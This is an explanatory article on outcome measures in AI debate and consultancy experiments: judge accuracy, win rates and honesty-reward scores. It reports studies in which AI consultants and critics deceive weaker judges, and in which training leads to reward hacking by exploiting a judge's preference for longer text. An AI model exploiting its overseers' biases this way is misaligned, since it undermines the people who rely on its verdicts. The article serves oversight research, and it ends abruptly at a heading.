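# Judge accuracy, honest-side win rate and calibration as outcome measures in AI debate experiments

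## Debate experiments and what can be measured in them

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose answers the supervisor cannot check alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems, and researchers have since tried it with people and with language models in every role. They mostly use questions with known answers so that they can check whether the judge chose correctly. They can measure how often the judge was right, how often a particular debater won, how good the judge's stated probabilities were, or how much better an AI does when arguing for the truth than when arguing against it. The same transcripts can give good results on one of these measures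 and poor results on another.

Debate experiments respond to a weakness in how developers train current models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that earn high ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot do this, training produces a model that merely sounds truthful. Raters could ask an expert, but the only expert available may be another AI system, which may also mislead them. Debate tries to address this problem by giving the expert an equally knowledgeable opponent that wins by exposing the expert's mistakes.

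Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to weigh only the line of objection and reply that the debaters picked as decisive, rather than everything there is to know about Alaska and Bali. Whether this favors the truth depends on the paper's central claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that experiments are the only way to find out whether the claim holds in a given setting.

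### Debate and consultancy

In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. In most later experiments, the experimenter instead takes a question with one correct and one incorrect answer and assigns one to each debater. The debater who defends the answer marked correct is the honest side, regardless of what that debater believes or how it argues. This label can be misleading, since Michael and colleagues found at least one debate in which the honest debater deliberately lied, thinking it the better tactic. The judge's verdict is the answer the judge finally picks.

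Irving and colleagues assigned the honest and lying sides in their first experiment. They reasoned that if the honest player can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and an agent that learns to play well will become honest. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels the programs chose to reveal. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, and the honest player won 88.9% of the debates. These figures are not quite comparable, because the classifier chose among ten digits when given random pixels but only between two in the debate. However, the liar could use whichever of the nine false digits worked best.

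The programs in that experiment had more information than the judge but no special skill in reasoning. Irving and colleagues designed it this way because the AI systems of 2018 were weaker than people at most tasks, and information hidden from the judge could stand in for greater ability. Much of the later work makes the same substitution.

Debate also needs a baseline, so Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser, the consultant, who defends one of the two answers. The experimenter assigns the consultant the correct answer half of the time and the incorrect answer the other half. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person rates the output of one system that may be trying to fool them. They acknowledge that a real assistant would usually be right more than half of the time. For this reason, Kenton, Siegel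 and colleagues (2024) suspect in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that 50/50 consultancy is a weak baseline for debate, and they also ran open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

Two probabilities describe how a judge behaves in consultancy. Let *h* be the probability that the judge sides with an honest consultant, and *d* the probability that the judge sides with a dishonest one. The judge is right when siding with an honest consultant and also when rejecting a dishonest one, so with assigned sides

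judge accuracy in consultancy = ½*h* + ½(1 − *d*).

A judge who believes everyone (*h* = *d* = 1) scores 50%, the same as flipping a coin, and so does a judge who believes no one.

### The 2023 experiment on hard reading questions

Michael and colleagues needed questions that an expert could answer but a judge could not answer from general knowledge. They took them from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, each about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Hired writers read each text in full and wrote questions with four options. Five readers then had 45 seconds with the text for each question, while other readers took as long as they liked. About half of the 6,737 questions counted as hard, meaning that most of the hurried readers got them wrong. The majority vote of three new readers with unlimited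 time was correct on 89.1% of these hard questions, so people who read the text carefully can answer most of them.

For the debates, Michael and colleagues narrowed the hard half further, to questions about science fiction stories that every unhurried reader had answered correctly and that those readers said took more than a sentence or two of the text to answer. They cut the four options to two, the correct answer and the wrong one that readers had most often named as the best distractor. Because the stories are fiction, a judge who has not read them has almost no basis for choosing an answer. In 91% of the debates, the judge's opening probability was between 45% and 55%.

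Each debate began with the judge reading the question and giving an opening probability for each answer. Both debaters, who could see the whole story, then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge, debater A and debater B took turns until the judge chose to stop. A turn could be up to 750 characters long, of which up to 250 could be quotation, and the software highlighted quotes that matched the story word for word so that the judge knew they were real. On each turn, the judge could ask questions and gave new probabilities. A leaderboard ranked judges by the logarithm of their final probability for the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Consultancy followed the same rules, except that the single consultant had double the space.

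The nineteen participants, who each served as both debater and judge, were twelve undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student. In some sessions GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, replaced the human debaters or consultant, but the judges were always human. The team collected 413 sessions between February and August 2023.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | *h* | *d* |
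|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | – | – |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | about 0.88 (our arithmetic) | 0.40 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | – | – |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 0.74 | 0.13 |

Michael and colleagues report that dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. The value of *h* for human consultants can be calculated from that figure and the 74% overall accuracy if the sessions were split evenly between honest and dishonest consultants. With GPT-4 as consultant, judges were right 74% of the time when it defended the correct answer and 87% of the time when it defended the wrong one. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied badly enough for judges to notice, whereas a judge who never catches the consultant in a lie can still have doubts.

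Only the difference between human debate and human consultancy was statistically significant, and only narrowly (p = 0.04). The reported figures are consistent with 130 correct verdicts out of 154 in debate and 71 out of 96 in consultancy, and one more wrong verdict among the debates would have raised the p-value from the same test to about 0.06 (our arithmetic). The conditions were also not perfectly matched, because the team devised consultancy only in June 2023 and added GPT-4 in July, by which time the pool of participants had changed. The difference remained significant, at p = 0.0487, after a correction for which judge heard which session.

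The mistakes help to explain the gap between debate and consultancy. In 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, a failure that an opponent with access to the story can prevent. In 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had overlooked or misused evidence in the story. Michael and colleagues infer that more skillful debaters would make debate better and consultancy worse. They point out that when people replaced GPT-4, judge accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. But neither change was statistically significant on its own, so the error analysis is stronger evidence for their inference than the accuracy figures are.

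GPT-4 is several generations old, so the two AI rows in the table are not evidence about current models. The experiment mattered because earlier ones had failed. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tried one- and two-turn debates on the same dataset and found that they did not significantly help judges, who in that study could skim the story themselves. Within months of the 2023 result, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stronger language models as debaters on the same kind of question, and human judges reached 88% accuracy in debate, compared with 78% in consultancy.

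Later studies with human judges stopped using hidden stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose by 6.9% after debate and fell by 1.3% after consultancy. In the newest of these experiments, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific developments before judges, roughly half of whom started with a false belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy, a drop well within chance. The absolute levels differ greatly from the 84% of 2023, as expected given the different judges, questions and kind of advantage the debaters hold, but debate again did better than consultancy.

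### Two purposes of debate

The right measure of success depends partly on what the debate is for. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, distinguish two uses. One is to detect false statements from a fully trained model, so that its user gets the right answer. The other is to train a model with a reward that makes honesty its best strategy.

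People who use debate to get an answer act on the verdict, so judge accuracy is the measure that matters to them. Often they will not have two debaters. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people who oversee a deployed model are usually deciding whether to accept one model's answer, which has the structure of consultancy. Accuracy then depends on the share of advisers who are honest. If 90% were honest and judges still trusted them at the 2023 rates, accuracy would be 0.9*h* + 0.1(1 − *d*), where *h* and *d* are the rates at which judges sided with honest and dishonest consultants. That gives about 85% for the human consultants and 75% for GPT-4 (our arithmetic). In the experiment, where half the consultants were honest, GPT-4 consultancy was more accurate, 80% to 74%. Judges who knew that most advisers were honest would probably trust them more, so these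 figures are rough, but the order can clearly reverse.

In training, the judge's verdict serves as a reward. Nobody needs to act on it, and it matters because of the behavior it encourages. Irving and colleagues had this use in mind, noting that after training the system can simply state its answer without a debate. For this purpose, the useful comparison is between *h* and *d*, because it shows how much more often an adviser gets its way by defending the truth, and it doesn't depend on what fraction of advisers is honest at the start. The two kinds of judging error are also no longer equivalent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) argues that a judge who endorses a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a judge who rejects a right answer only withholds a reward.

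For years, the evidence on training with debate was mostly indirect. Kenton and colleagues (2024) measured judge accuracy using existing models, without training any, and described it as a proxy for how useful a protocol would be as a training signal. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model with debate on mathematics problems with known answers. The model learned both to solve problems and to attack solutions, and a weaker model voted eight times on whether each solution was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor. The researchers used the answer key only for measurement, not to compute the reward.

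In the runs without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less accurate. The solver was learning to win the judge's approval without being correct, a failure that researchers call reward hacking. With a critic, the verdicts remained reliable for much longer, though accuracy on problems outside the training set peaked only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. That small gain is less useful for measurement than the evidence that reward can rise while accuracy falls within a single training run, which only the answer key revealed.

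### What researchers propose to report

The choice of measure depends on the experiment's purpose, but also on which data experimenters expect to have and how far they trust the baseline. The most common choice is judge accuracy, which Michael and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues (2024) both put first because they think a supervision protocol should lead the supervisor to correct verdicts. Khan and colleagues add the debaters' win rate, which needs no correct labels and so can be used on questions that nobody can mark. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call judge accuracy the wrong measure for alignment and would report the reward for honesty, meaning the score an AI earns by arguing for the true answer minus the score it earns by arguing for the false one. Another option is to score the judge's probabilities, so that a judge who was wrong at 55% confidence is penalized less than one who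 was wrong at 99%. When the AI picks its own side, Elasky and colleagues prefer class-balanced measures, which give right and wrong answers equal weight, because plain accuracy can overstate the skill of a judge who approves nearly everything.

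## Judge accuracy and win rate, and why they can diverge

Researchers compute judge accuracy and win rate from the same records, which list who defended which answer and which answer the judge picked. Accuracy is how often the judge's pick matches the answer key, and a win rate is how often the judge sided with a particular debater. In the simplest debates, accuracy equals the win rate of the debater defending the correct answer. But "win rate" in published work usually means how often a given model wins over many debates, in half of which it defends the wrong answer. That number can rise while judges become less accurate.

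### The case for each measure

A supervisor who acts on a judge's verdicts needs them to be accurate. Accuracy also allows comparisons between protocols, because a verdict is right or wrong however many advisers spoke. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) uses accuracy to test whether a protocol leads judges to the truth, and win rate to check that a debater has learned what its training rewarded.

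Measuring judge accuracy requires an answer key, but debate is meant for questions that don't have one. Khan and colleagues object that earlier researchers wanted a method for unlabelled questions but evaluated it with metrics that assume labels. Some questions may not have a correct answer at all. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models debated subjective questions, so the researchers could not compute judge accuracy.

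Win rate can be computed without an answer key, so Khan and colleagues could use it to choose prompts and settings for their debaters. It is also close to what debaters try to maximize. In the 2023 experiment, Michael and colleagues ranked their human debaters by the logarithm of the judge's final probability for their answer, with separate leaderboards for the correct and incorrect sides. AI debaters in training get a similar reward, based on the judge's votes or confidence.

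Researchers have a reason to select debaters by win rate even when they have an answer key. Models trained to be helpful and honest sometimes concede when they have to defend a wrong answer, and each concession leads the judge to the correct answer. Khan and colleagues reworded a small part of one prompt and found concessions on an extra 3% of questions. Tuning prompts for judge accuracy would therefore tend to favour debaters that concede.

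Suppose that model C concedes whenever it is assigned the wrong answer, while model F argues as hard as it can for whichever answer it is assigned. Judge accuracy is 100% in debates between two copies of C and, say, 80% in debates between two copies of F. When C debates F, C wins 80% of the time with the correct answer and never with the wrong one, so its overall win rate is 40% if it is assigned each answer equally often. A researcher would therefore choose C when selecting for judge accuracy but F when selecting for win rate. F is the better choice for testing debate, because the test is meant to show whether judges can cope with an opponent who is trying to mislead them.

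Win rate has its own weakness because it reflects the judge's biases. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament in which they told debaters to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. The longer arguments did better with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Finding this bias didn't require an answer key, but someone had to suspect it first. The researchers worried that they could no longer tell a better debater from a wordier one, so they set strict word limits.

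### When the two numbers are the same

Take a debate with two answers, one of them correct. One debater defends each answer, and the judge must pick one. If the judge picks the correct answer, the verdict is accurate and the honest side wins. If the judge picks the other answer, the verdict is inaccurate and the honest side loses. Since the two outcomes coincide in every single debate, they also coincide on average:

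honest-side win rate = judge accuracy.

The dishonest side's win rate is then one minus accuracy, so a dishonest-side win rate of 16% in such debates is the same result as a judge accuracy of 84%.

This identity depends on each of the conditions. Suppose first that the judge may abstain. In 100 debates, the honest side wins 60, the dishonest side wins 20 and the judge abstains in the other 20. Accuracy is 60% if an abstention counts as an error, 75% if the researcher drops the abstentions and 70% if each one counts as half. The honest side's win rate also depends on how abstentions are counted, and a researcher may count them differently for the two measures.

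Experimenters usually avoid the problem of ties by forcing a choice. The human judges in Khan and colleagues' study had to state a confidence between 55% and 95% in the answer they chose, so they could not report 50%. Arnesen and colleagues count a judge as correct only if the judge assigns more than 50% to the correct answer, so an exact tie counts as an error.

A tie can also arise from how researchers handle AI judges. Language models often favor an answer because of its position, so Khan and colleagues had AI judges read each debate twice, with the order of the debaters swapped. If the verdict flips, each debater gets one win, which is effectively a draw. Judge accuracy still equals the honest side's win rate in this case, because both are averaged over the two readings.

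The identity also fails when both answers are wrong, which can happen if debaters choose their own answers from a longer list. One debater still wins, but the judge cannot be right. Suppose this happens in 20 debates out of 100, and the honest side wins 64 of the other 80. The honest side's win rate is 80%, because it covers only the debates that have an honest side, while accuracy over all 100 debates is 64%.

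Finally, both debaters may defend the same answer. In Elasky and colleagues' version of debate, a proposer offers a solution and a critic may agree or disagree with it, so both can win or both can lose. If the critic always agrees and the judge always accepts, each debater wins every time, but the judge is right only as often as the proposer, perhaps 70% of the time.

Even when judge accuracy equals honest-side win rate, both measure agreement with the answer *marked* correct, which may be wrong. Michael and colleagues asked debaters after each debate whether the marked answer was correct. The debaters called it totally ambiguous 10% of the time and rated it on the incorrect side of the scale another 3% of the time. If the answer key is wrong, a judge who picks the correct answer lowers both measures, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

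### The win rate of a model

The honest side's win rate is of little use for comparing two models as debaters, because researchers want to know how well each model argues both sides. They therefore have the models debate each question twice, swapping answers the second time, so that each model defends the easier answer once.

Call the models D and E. Let *a* be the rate at which D wins when D is honest, and let *b* be the rate at which E wins when E is honest. When E is honest, D is defending the wrong answer and wins the remaining 1 − *b*. Each arrangement makes up half of the debates, so

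D's win rate = (*a* + 1 − *b*)/2.

The judge is right whenever the honest model wins, whichever model that is:

judge accuracy = (*a* + *b*)/2.

The win rate depends on the difference between *a* and *b*, and accuracy depends on their sum, so neither number determines the other. The table shows three invented cases, each with 100 debates in which D is honest and 100 in which E is honest.

| Case | D's wins when honest | E's wins when honest | D's win rate | Judge accuracy |
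|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth helps both models | 90 | 70 | (90 + 30)/200 = 60% | (90 + 70)/200 = 80% |
| Truth makes no difference | 60 | 40 | (60 + 60)/200 = 60% | (60 + 40)/200 = 50% |
| D concedes when wrong | 80 | 100 | (80 + 0)/200 = 40% | (80 + 100)/200 = 90% |

D has the same win rate in the first two cases, although the judge is right 80% of the time in the first and 50% in the second. In the second case, D wins 60 debates out of 100 with the correct answer and 60 out of 100 with the wrong one. D is the better debater, but being right doesn't help it win. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* suggests one way this could happen. It argues that a debater assigned the wrong answer isn't necessarily lying, since it may believe that answer, and that it may then defend it just as well as its opponent defends the right one.

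If a researcher reports both numbers, readers can recover *a* and *b*. Adding the two equations gives *a* = accuracy + win rate − ½, and subtracting the second from the first gives *b* = accuracy − win rate + ½. Since *a* and *b* must lie between 0 and 1, the distances of accuracy and win rate from 50% can add up to at most 50 percentage points. With a win rate of 60%, accuracy could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. But if D wins 95% of its debates over both sides, it must win nearly all of those in which it argues for the wrong answer, so accuracy must be between 45% and 55%.

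Judge accuracy also limits how much win rates can vary. If the judge is right 90% of the time, every model's win rate must fall between 40% and 60%, because whoever has the correct answer nearly always wins. Small differences between models in a tournament may therefore reflect an accurate judge rather than equally skilled models.

In self-play, D and E are copies of one model, so *a* equals *b*. The formulas then give an accuracy of *a* and a win rate of exactly one half, however skilled the model is. Researchers studying debating skill therefore usually have different models play each other to find out which is more persuasive, and then have each model play itself to find out how accurate judges are when both sides are equally skilled.

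### What happens when a consultant wins more

Consultancy has no opponent, so nothing holds the average win rate at one half. With assigned sides, it is the average of *h* and *d*, the rates at which the judge sides with honest and dishonest consultants:

consultant's win rate = (*h* + *d*)/2,

while judge accuracy is still (*h* + 1 − *d*)/2.

A consultant who becomes more persuasive may raise *h*, *d* or both. The win rate rises by half the sum of the two increases. Accuracy changes by half the increase in *h* minus half the increase in *d*, so greater persuasiveness makes judges less accurate exactly when it helps dishonest consultants more than honest ones.

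Michael and colleagues' two kinds of consultant differ in this way. The paper does not give the sizes of the honest and dishonest groups, but we can work them out from its percentages. By our arithmetic, only an even split of the 76 sessions for GPT-4 reproduces all three published figures. It gives 28 correct verdicts out of 38 with honest consultants (74%), 33 out of 38 with dishonest ones (87%) and 61 out of 76 overall (80%).

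The human figures allow a wider range of values for *h*. The estimate of 0.88 assumes that the 96 sessions also split evenly between honest and dishonest. If chance had produced 53 honest and 43 dishonest sessions, *h* would be about 0.85. With 43 honest and 53 dishonest, it would be about 0.91.

| Consultant | *h* | *d* | Consultant's win rate (our arithmetic) | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
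| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 43% | 80% |
| Humans | about 0.88 | 0.40 | about 64% | 74% |

Human consultants persuaded judges much more often than GPT-4 did, but their judges were right less often. The human consultants' win rate was about 14 points higher than GPT-4's when they were honest and 27 points higher when they were dishonest. Because a dishonest consultant wins only when the judge chooses the wrong answer, the larger dishonest gain outweighed the honest one, and judge accuracy was about six points lower overall.

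Dishonest people deceived the judge in about 19 of 48 sessions, while dishonest GPT-4 did so in 5 of 38 (p = 0.007, assuming the even split and treating every session as independent; our arithmetic). This is fairly strong evidence that dishonest people deceive judges more often than dishonest GPT-4 does, but the evidence that people lower overall accuracy is weak, because the six-point drop is not statistically significant. Within the GPT-4 sessions, judges did better against a dishonest consultant than with an honest one, but the evidence for this pattern is less secure because it rests on five verdicts out of 76 (p of about 0.15; our arithmetic).

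### Do better debaters make judges more accurate?

Irving and colleagues' proposal requires win rate and accuracy to rise together in practice, but the algebra doesn't show whether they do. Khan and colleagues tested this without training any models, by making debaters of many different strengths and measuring judge accuracy with each.

They used the same kind of hidden-story questions as Michael and colleagues. Each debate had three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds. A debater could write up to 150 words per round and a consultant up to 300, so the judge read at most 900 words either way. As in the 2023 experiment, software marked which quotations were genuine.

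Khan and colleagues varied the debaters' skill mostly through best-of-*N* sampling. A model writes *N* arguments for its side, and a second model picks the one most likely to persuade the judge. Like the judge, the second model cannot see the story. It reads each argument beside a dummy reply from the opponent and gives the probability that it would choose the debater's answer, and the argument with the highest probability is used in the debate. This score doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so the method selects only for persuasiveness. In some versions, the debater also revised a draft after another model criticized it, but this improved debaters less than choosing among more drafts did.

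Khan and colleagues applied these methods to four language models, which produced twenty debaters. Pairing every debater with every other would have required 190 matchups, so they matched each one with four opponents of similar standing, as in a Swiss chess tournament. They summarized the results as Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players' ratings corresponds to an expected win rate. Then they had each debater play itself on 400 different questions and recorded the judge's accuracy.

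Debaters that won more in the tournament led judges to more accurate verdicts in self-play. Models were also more persuasive when they had the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters. The pattern held with three AI judges, although the strongest judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was the most accurate with every debater. With consultants, however, judges became less accurate as the consultants won more often.

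A debater's win rate against other models doesn't limit the judge's accuracy when that debater plays itself, because the two are measured in different debates. Khan and colleagues also used different questions for each. The rise in accuracy was therefore not guaranteed, and other models or judges might not have produced it.

The decline in judge accuracy under consultancy follows partly from how accuracy and win rate are defined. When the judge agrees with every consultant, the win rate is 100% and accuracy must be 50%. Khan and colleagues included this as a data point when they fitted a line to their results. Arnesen and colleagues note that the judge in that study agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. At a 90% win rate, accuracy cannot exceed 60%, however good the arguments are (our arithmetic). Khan and colleagues report 54% accuracy for AI judges listening to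 their best consultant.

Arithmetic is only part of the explanation. A consultant that became more convincing only when honest would raise both its win rate and judge accuracy, until *h* reached its maximum. But Khan and colleagues found that selection helped consultants more when they were assigned the wrong answer. They attribute this to the models' earlier training, in which developers had already taught them to argue well for correct answers, leaving more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

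Repeated judging also suggests that judges' errors in consultancy differ in kind from those in debate. When Khan and colleagues took a majority vote over several verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo, accuracy rose by about four points in debate but fell by up to half a point in consultancy. Voting cancels random errors, but it doesn't correct a consistent tendency to believe the consultant.

One reason to be careful about the encouraging result for debate is that the model that selected the arguments was usually the same model as the judge. When Khan and colleagues used a different model to select arguments, accuracy was lower and rose less clearly with the debater's skill. They reply that the upward trend appeared with judges that had played no part in the selection. This is a fair answer to the worry that debaters had merely learned one judge's preferences, but it doesn't show that the trend would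 hold under much stronger selection.

The verified quotations also matter. Judges were more accurate when debaters could only quote than when they could only argue. A debater with a false answer can make up a story that fits it, and a judge who has never seen the text cannot tell. Khan and colleagues accept that their finding is limited to settings where debaters can show the judge evidence it can trust. Much of the link between winning and truth may come from the correct side having better passages to quote.

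Human judges were persuaded by somewhat different things than the AI judges. Khan and colleagues gave human judges debates by two weaker debaters, one built on Claude 2.1 and one on GPT-3.5, and accuracy was lower than with GPT-4-Turbo, as the tournament would predict. But results with the two weaker debaters were very similar, even though the ratings implied that the Claude debater would beat the GPT-3.5 debater about 69% of the time, and that GPT-4-Turbo would beat the Claude debater only about 59% of the time (our arithmetic). Human judges' results therefore differed visibly across the smaller skill gap but not the larger one. A win rate measures persuasiveness to a particular judge, so developers who train debaters against an AI judge are relying on that judge to resemble the people it stands in for.

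### Training a model to win

Selecting the best of sixteen arguments is a mild form of optimization. Training changes the model itself, which gives it far more opportunity to discover tricks. Before 2024, the one attempt to improve judges' accuracy by training debaters had produced no significant gain. Arnesen and colleagues were the first to report a significant gain from such training.

The researchers began with Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and taught it the format with transcripts of human and GPT-4 debates. Then the model debated copies of itself. At each turn it wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each one to the end, where an AI judge stated how confident it was in the answer the model was defending. The preferred speech was the one that led to higher confidence on average, regardless of whether that answer was correct. Direct preference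 optimization (DPO) then adjusted the model to make preferred speeches more likely, using the size of the difference in confidence to set how strong each preference should be. Each of the two rounds of training added 7,512 such pairs of speeches.

The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had fine-tuned on human judges' verdicts, partly because the original model agreed with consultants too often. It sided with them 72% of the time even before they were trained to persuade it, which would have made consultancy look worse than it would with a more skeptical judge.

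Training made the model better at winning debates. In a tournament between versions saved at different stages of training, the win rate rose from 31% for the starting model to 67% for the final one. Judge accuracy in self-play, on 433 questions the models had not trained on, rose by 4 percentage points. This gain is highly statistically significant (p < 10⁻⁶) but much smaller than the 36-point increase in win rate.

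Those win rates do not fit the formulas above exactly, because Arnesen and colleagues define a win over a pair of debates. The two models debate a question twice, with sides swapped, and the model that gets the higher average confidence from the judge wins. Suppose the judge gives D 90% when D is honest and gives E 80% when E is honest. The judge is right both times, and counting each debate separately would give each model one win. But D's average is (90 + 20)/2 = 55%, so D wins the pair. Under this rule, a model could win every pair even if the judge was right in every debate.

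The final model beat the starting model 82.5% of the time. If that were an ordinary win rate, the judge could have been right in at most 67.5% of those debates (our arithmetic), below the 77% average accuracy in self-play. That limit doesn't apply here because wins were counted over pairs.

The consultants in the same study also became more persuasive with training. The judge sided with them 36% of the time before training and 50% or 52% afterwards (the paper gives both figures), but accuracy showed no trend and averaged 68%. If accuracy was 68% throughout, a win rate of 36% implies *h* = 0.54 and *d* = 0.18, and a win rate of 50% implies *h* = 0.68 and *d* = 0.32 (our arithmetic). By this estimate, training raised the win rates of honest and dishonest consultants by the same 14 points, so the effects on accuracy cancelled out. Accuracy alone would not show that the dishonest consultants'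 win rate had nearly doubled.

Arnesen and colleagues found that the trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the starting model's. The consultant quoted less as training went on, and nearly all of the quotations in its second speech repeated those in the first. The researchers also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had not been involved in training. Its verdicts correlated with the original judge's at 0.98 across the different versions of the debater, but at only 0.51 across those of the consultant. It seems that the debater had mostly learned what persuades judges in general, while the consultant had partly learned the original judge's particular weaknesses.

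This is better evidence for debate than the 4 points alone, but it doesn't support the usual explanation that debate works because the debaters refute each other. The judge was just as accurate after one round, in which neither side could answer the other, as after two. The judge seems to have benefited from seeing a case for each answer, and hardly at all from rebuttals. The results also come from a small model and one kind of question. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study found a similar link between skill and accuracy on reading questions but a weaker one on other tasks.

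### Winning with a wrong answer in the experiments of 2026

Newer experiments use mathematics and code, where one model proposes a solution and another criticizes it. The proposer may be right or wrong, so the experimenter no longer controls how often the honest side speaks first. A critic wins dishonestly if it persuades the judge to reject a correct solution, and a proposer does if it persuades the judge to accept a wrong one, even if the model's mistake is unintentional. The rates of these two kinds of dishonest win can change independently, and reporting only the total number of correct verdicts would mix them together.

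The 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues shows that a critic can win often without being right. In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critic's arguments grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long texts. The paper gives no judge accuracy for those runs, but a rough calculation illustrates the effect. The model started training slightly below the judge's own score of about 66% on these problems. If 65% of solutions were correct and the judge always sided with the critic, the judge would be right only 35% of the time (our arithmetic), while the critic would win every debate, mostly against correct solutions.

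In the main experiment, limits of up to 150 words on the critic's text prevented the critic from exploiting the judge. Kenton and colleagues still think that such exploitation is probably the default result of training with debate, unless developers restrict the players in some way. However, word limits may leave a critic with a sound objection too little room to explain it.

Kenton and colleagues also discuss a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, which had a similar design but a less reassuring result. Proposers became more accurate at mathematics during the same training that taught critics to mislead the judge and win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy, because the model could already solve most of them and Wells and colleagues had to limit how long it could reason. Carro and colleagues, reviewing this work later in 2026,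 describe preventing such exploitation as an open problem. They also cite a theoretical result that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, a risk that a more varied jury might reduce.

Elasky and colleagues did not train their models but report how often a wrong proposer wins, which is the equivalent of *d* in consultancy. They compared a judge who hears only the proposer with one who also hears a critic. In three of the five model pairs they tested, the judge with a critic accepted a smaller share of wrong answers, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and rejected about the same share of correct ones. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and debate had no measurable effect.

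Plain accuracy would make that improvement look smaller. The strongest model in their coding tests failed about a quarter of the time when working alone. If a proposer is wrong that often, cutting the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers by 10 percentage points raises overall accuracy by only 2.5 points (our arithmetic). As the proposer improves, its wrong answers have less effect on accuracy, even if the judge accepts all of them.

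## The case for measuring the reward for honesty

A judge who accepts everything an AI says will be right exactly as often as the AI is. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use an example of this, which they call OpenTrust, to argue against judge accuracy as a measure. Suppose an AI tells the truth 95% of the time and the judge always believes it. Accuracy is 95%, higher than human judges reached in any of the debates described above, but the judge has provided no oversight. If the AI is rewarded for approval, training gives it no incentive to stay truthful, because the judge would have approved a lie too.

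Human judges can come close to this. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a model was usually but not always correct. In one of their two studies, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. The other study used difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, so anyone who always deferred to it could expect to score 75%. Recchia and colleagues argue that an oversight protocol should have to do better than deference.

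### Scoring the AI for each side

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose to measure what the AI gains by being honest. The AI argues for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in another. In each run, its score is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to the answer it argued for. Let *p*(true) be that probability in the first run and *p*(false) the probability in the second. The agent score difference (ASD) is

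ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 in the first run and the false answer 0.6 in the second, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 with natural logarithms, so the AI does somewhat better by telling the truth. A negative ASD would mean that the AI does better by lying. OpenTrust has an ASD of zero because both probabilities are 1.

The two probabilities in the example can add up to 1.4 because they come from different runs, in which the judge heard different arguments. Within each run, the judge's probabilities add up to 1. The judge gave the true answer 0.8 and the false one 0.2 in the first run, and 0.4 and 0.6 in the second.

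When the judge only says yes or no, the corresponding quantity is *h* − *d*, which is how much more often the judge sides with honest consultants than with dishonest ones. Statisticians call it Youden's J. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses it to check that the results don't come merely from judges agreeing more or less often. For the 2023 consultants, we calculate that it is about 0.61 with GPT-4 and 0.48 with people.

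The two kinds of consultant rank in the same order on these figures as on judge accuracy, because accuracy with assigned sides depends only on *h* − *d*. A judge who follows OpenTrust scores only 50% in experiments with assigned sides. The OpenTrust objection therefore applies to accuracy when the AI chooses its own answer, but much less to accuracy in those experiments, which make up most of the debate literature.

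### When ASD measures the judge

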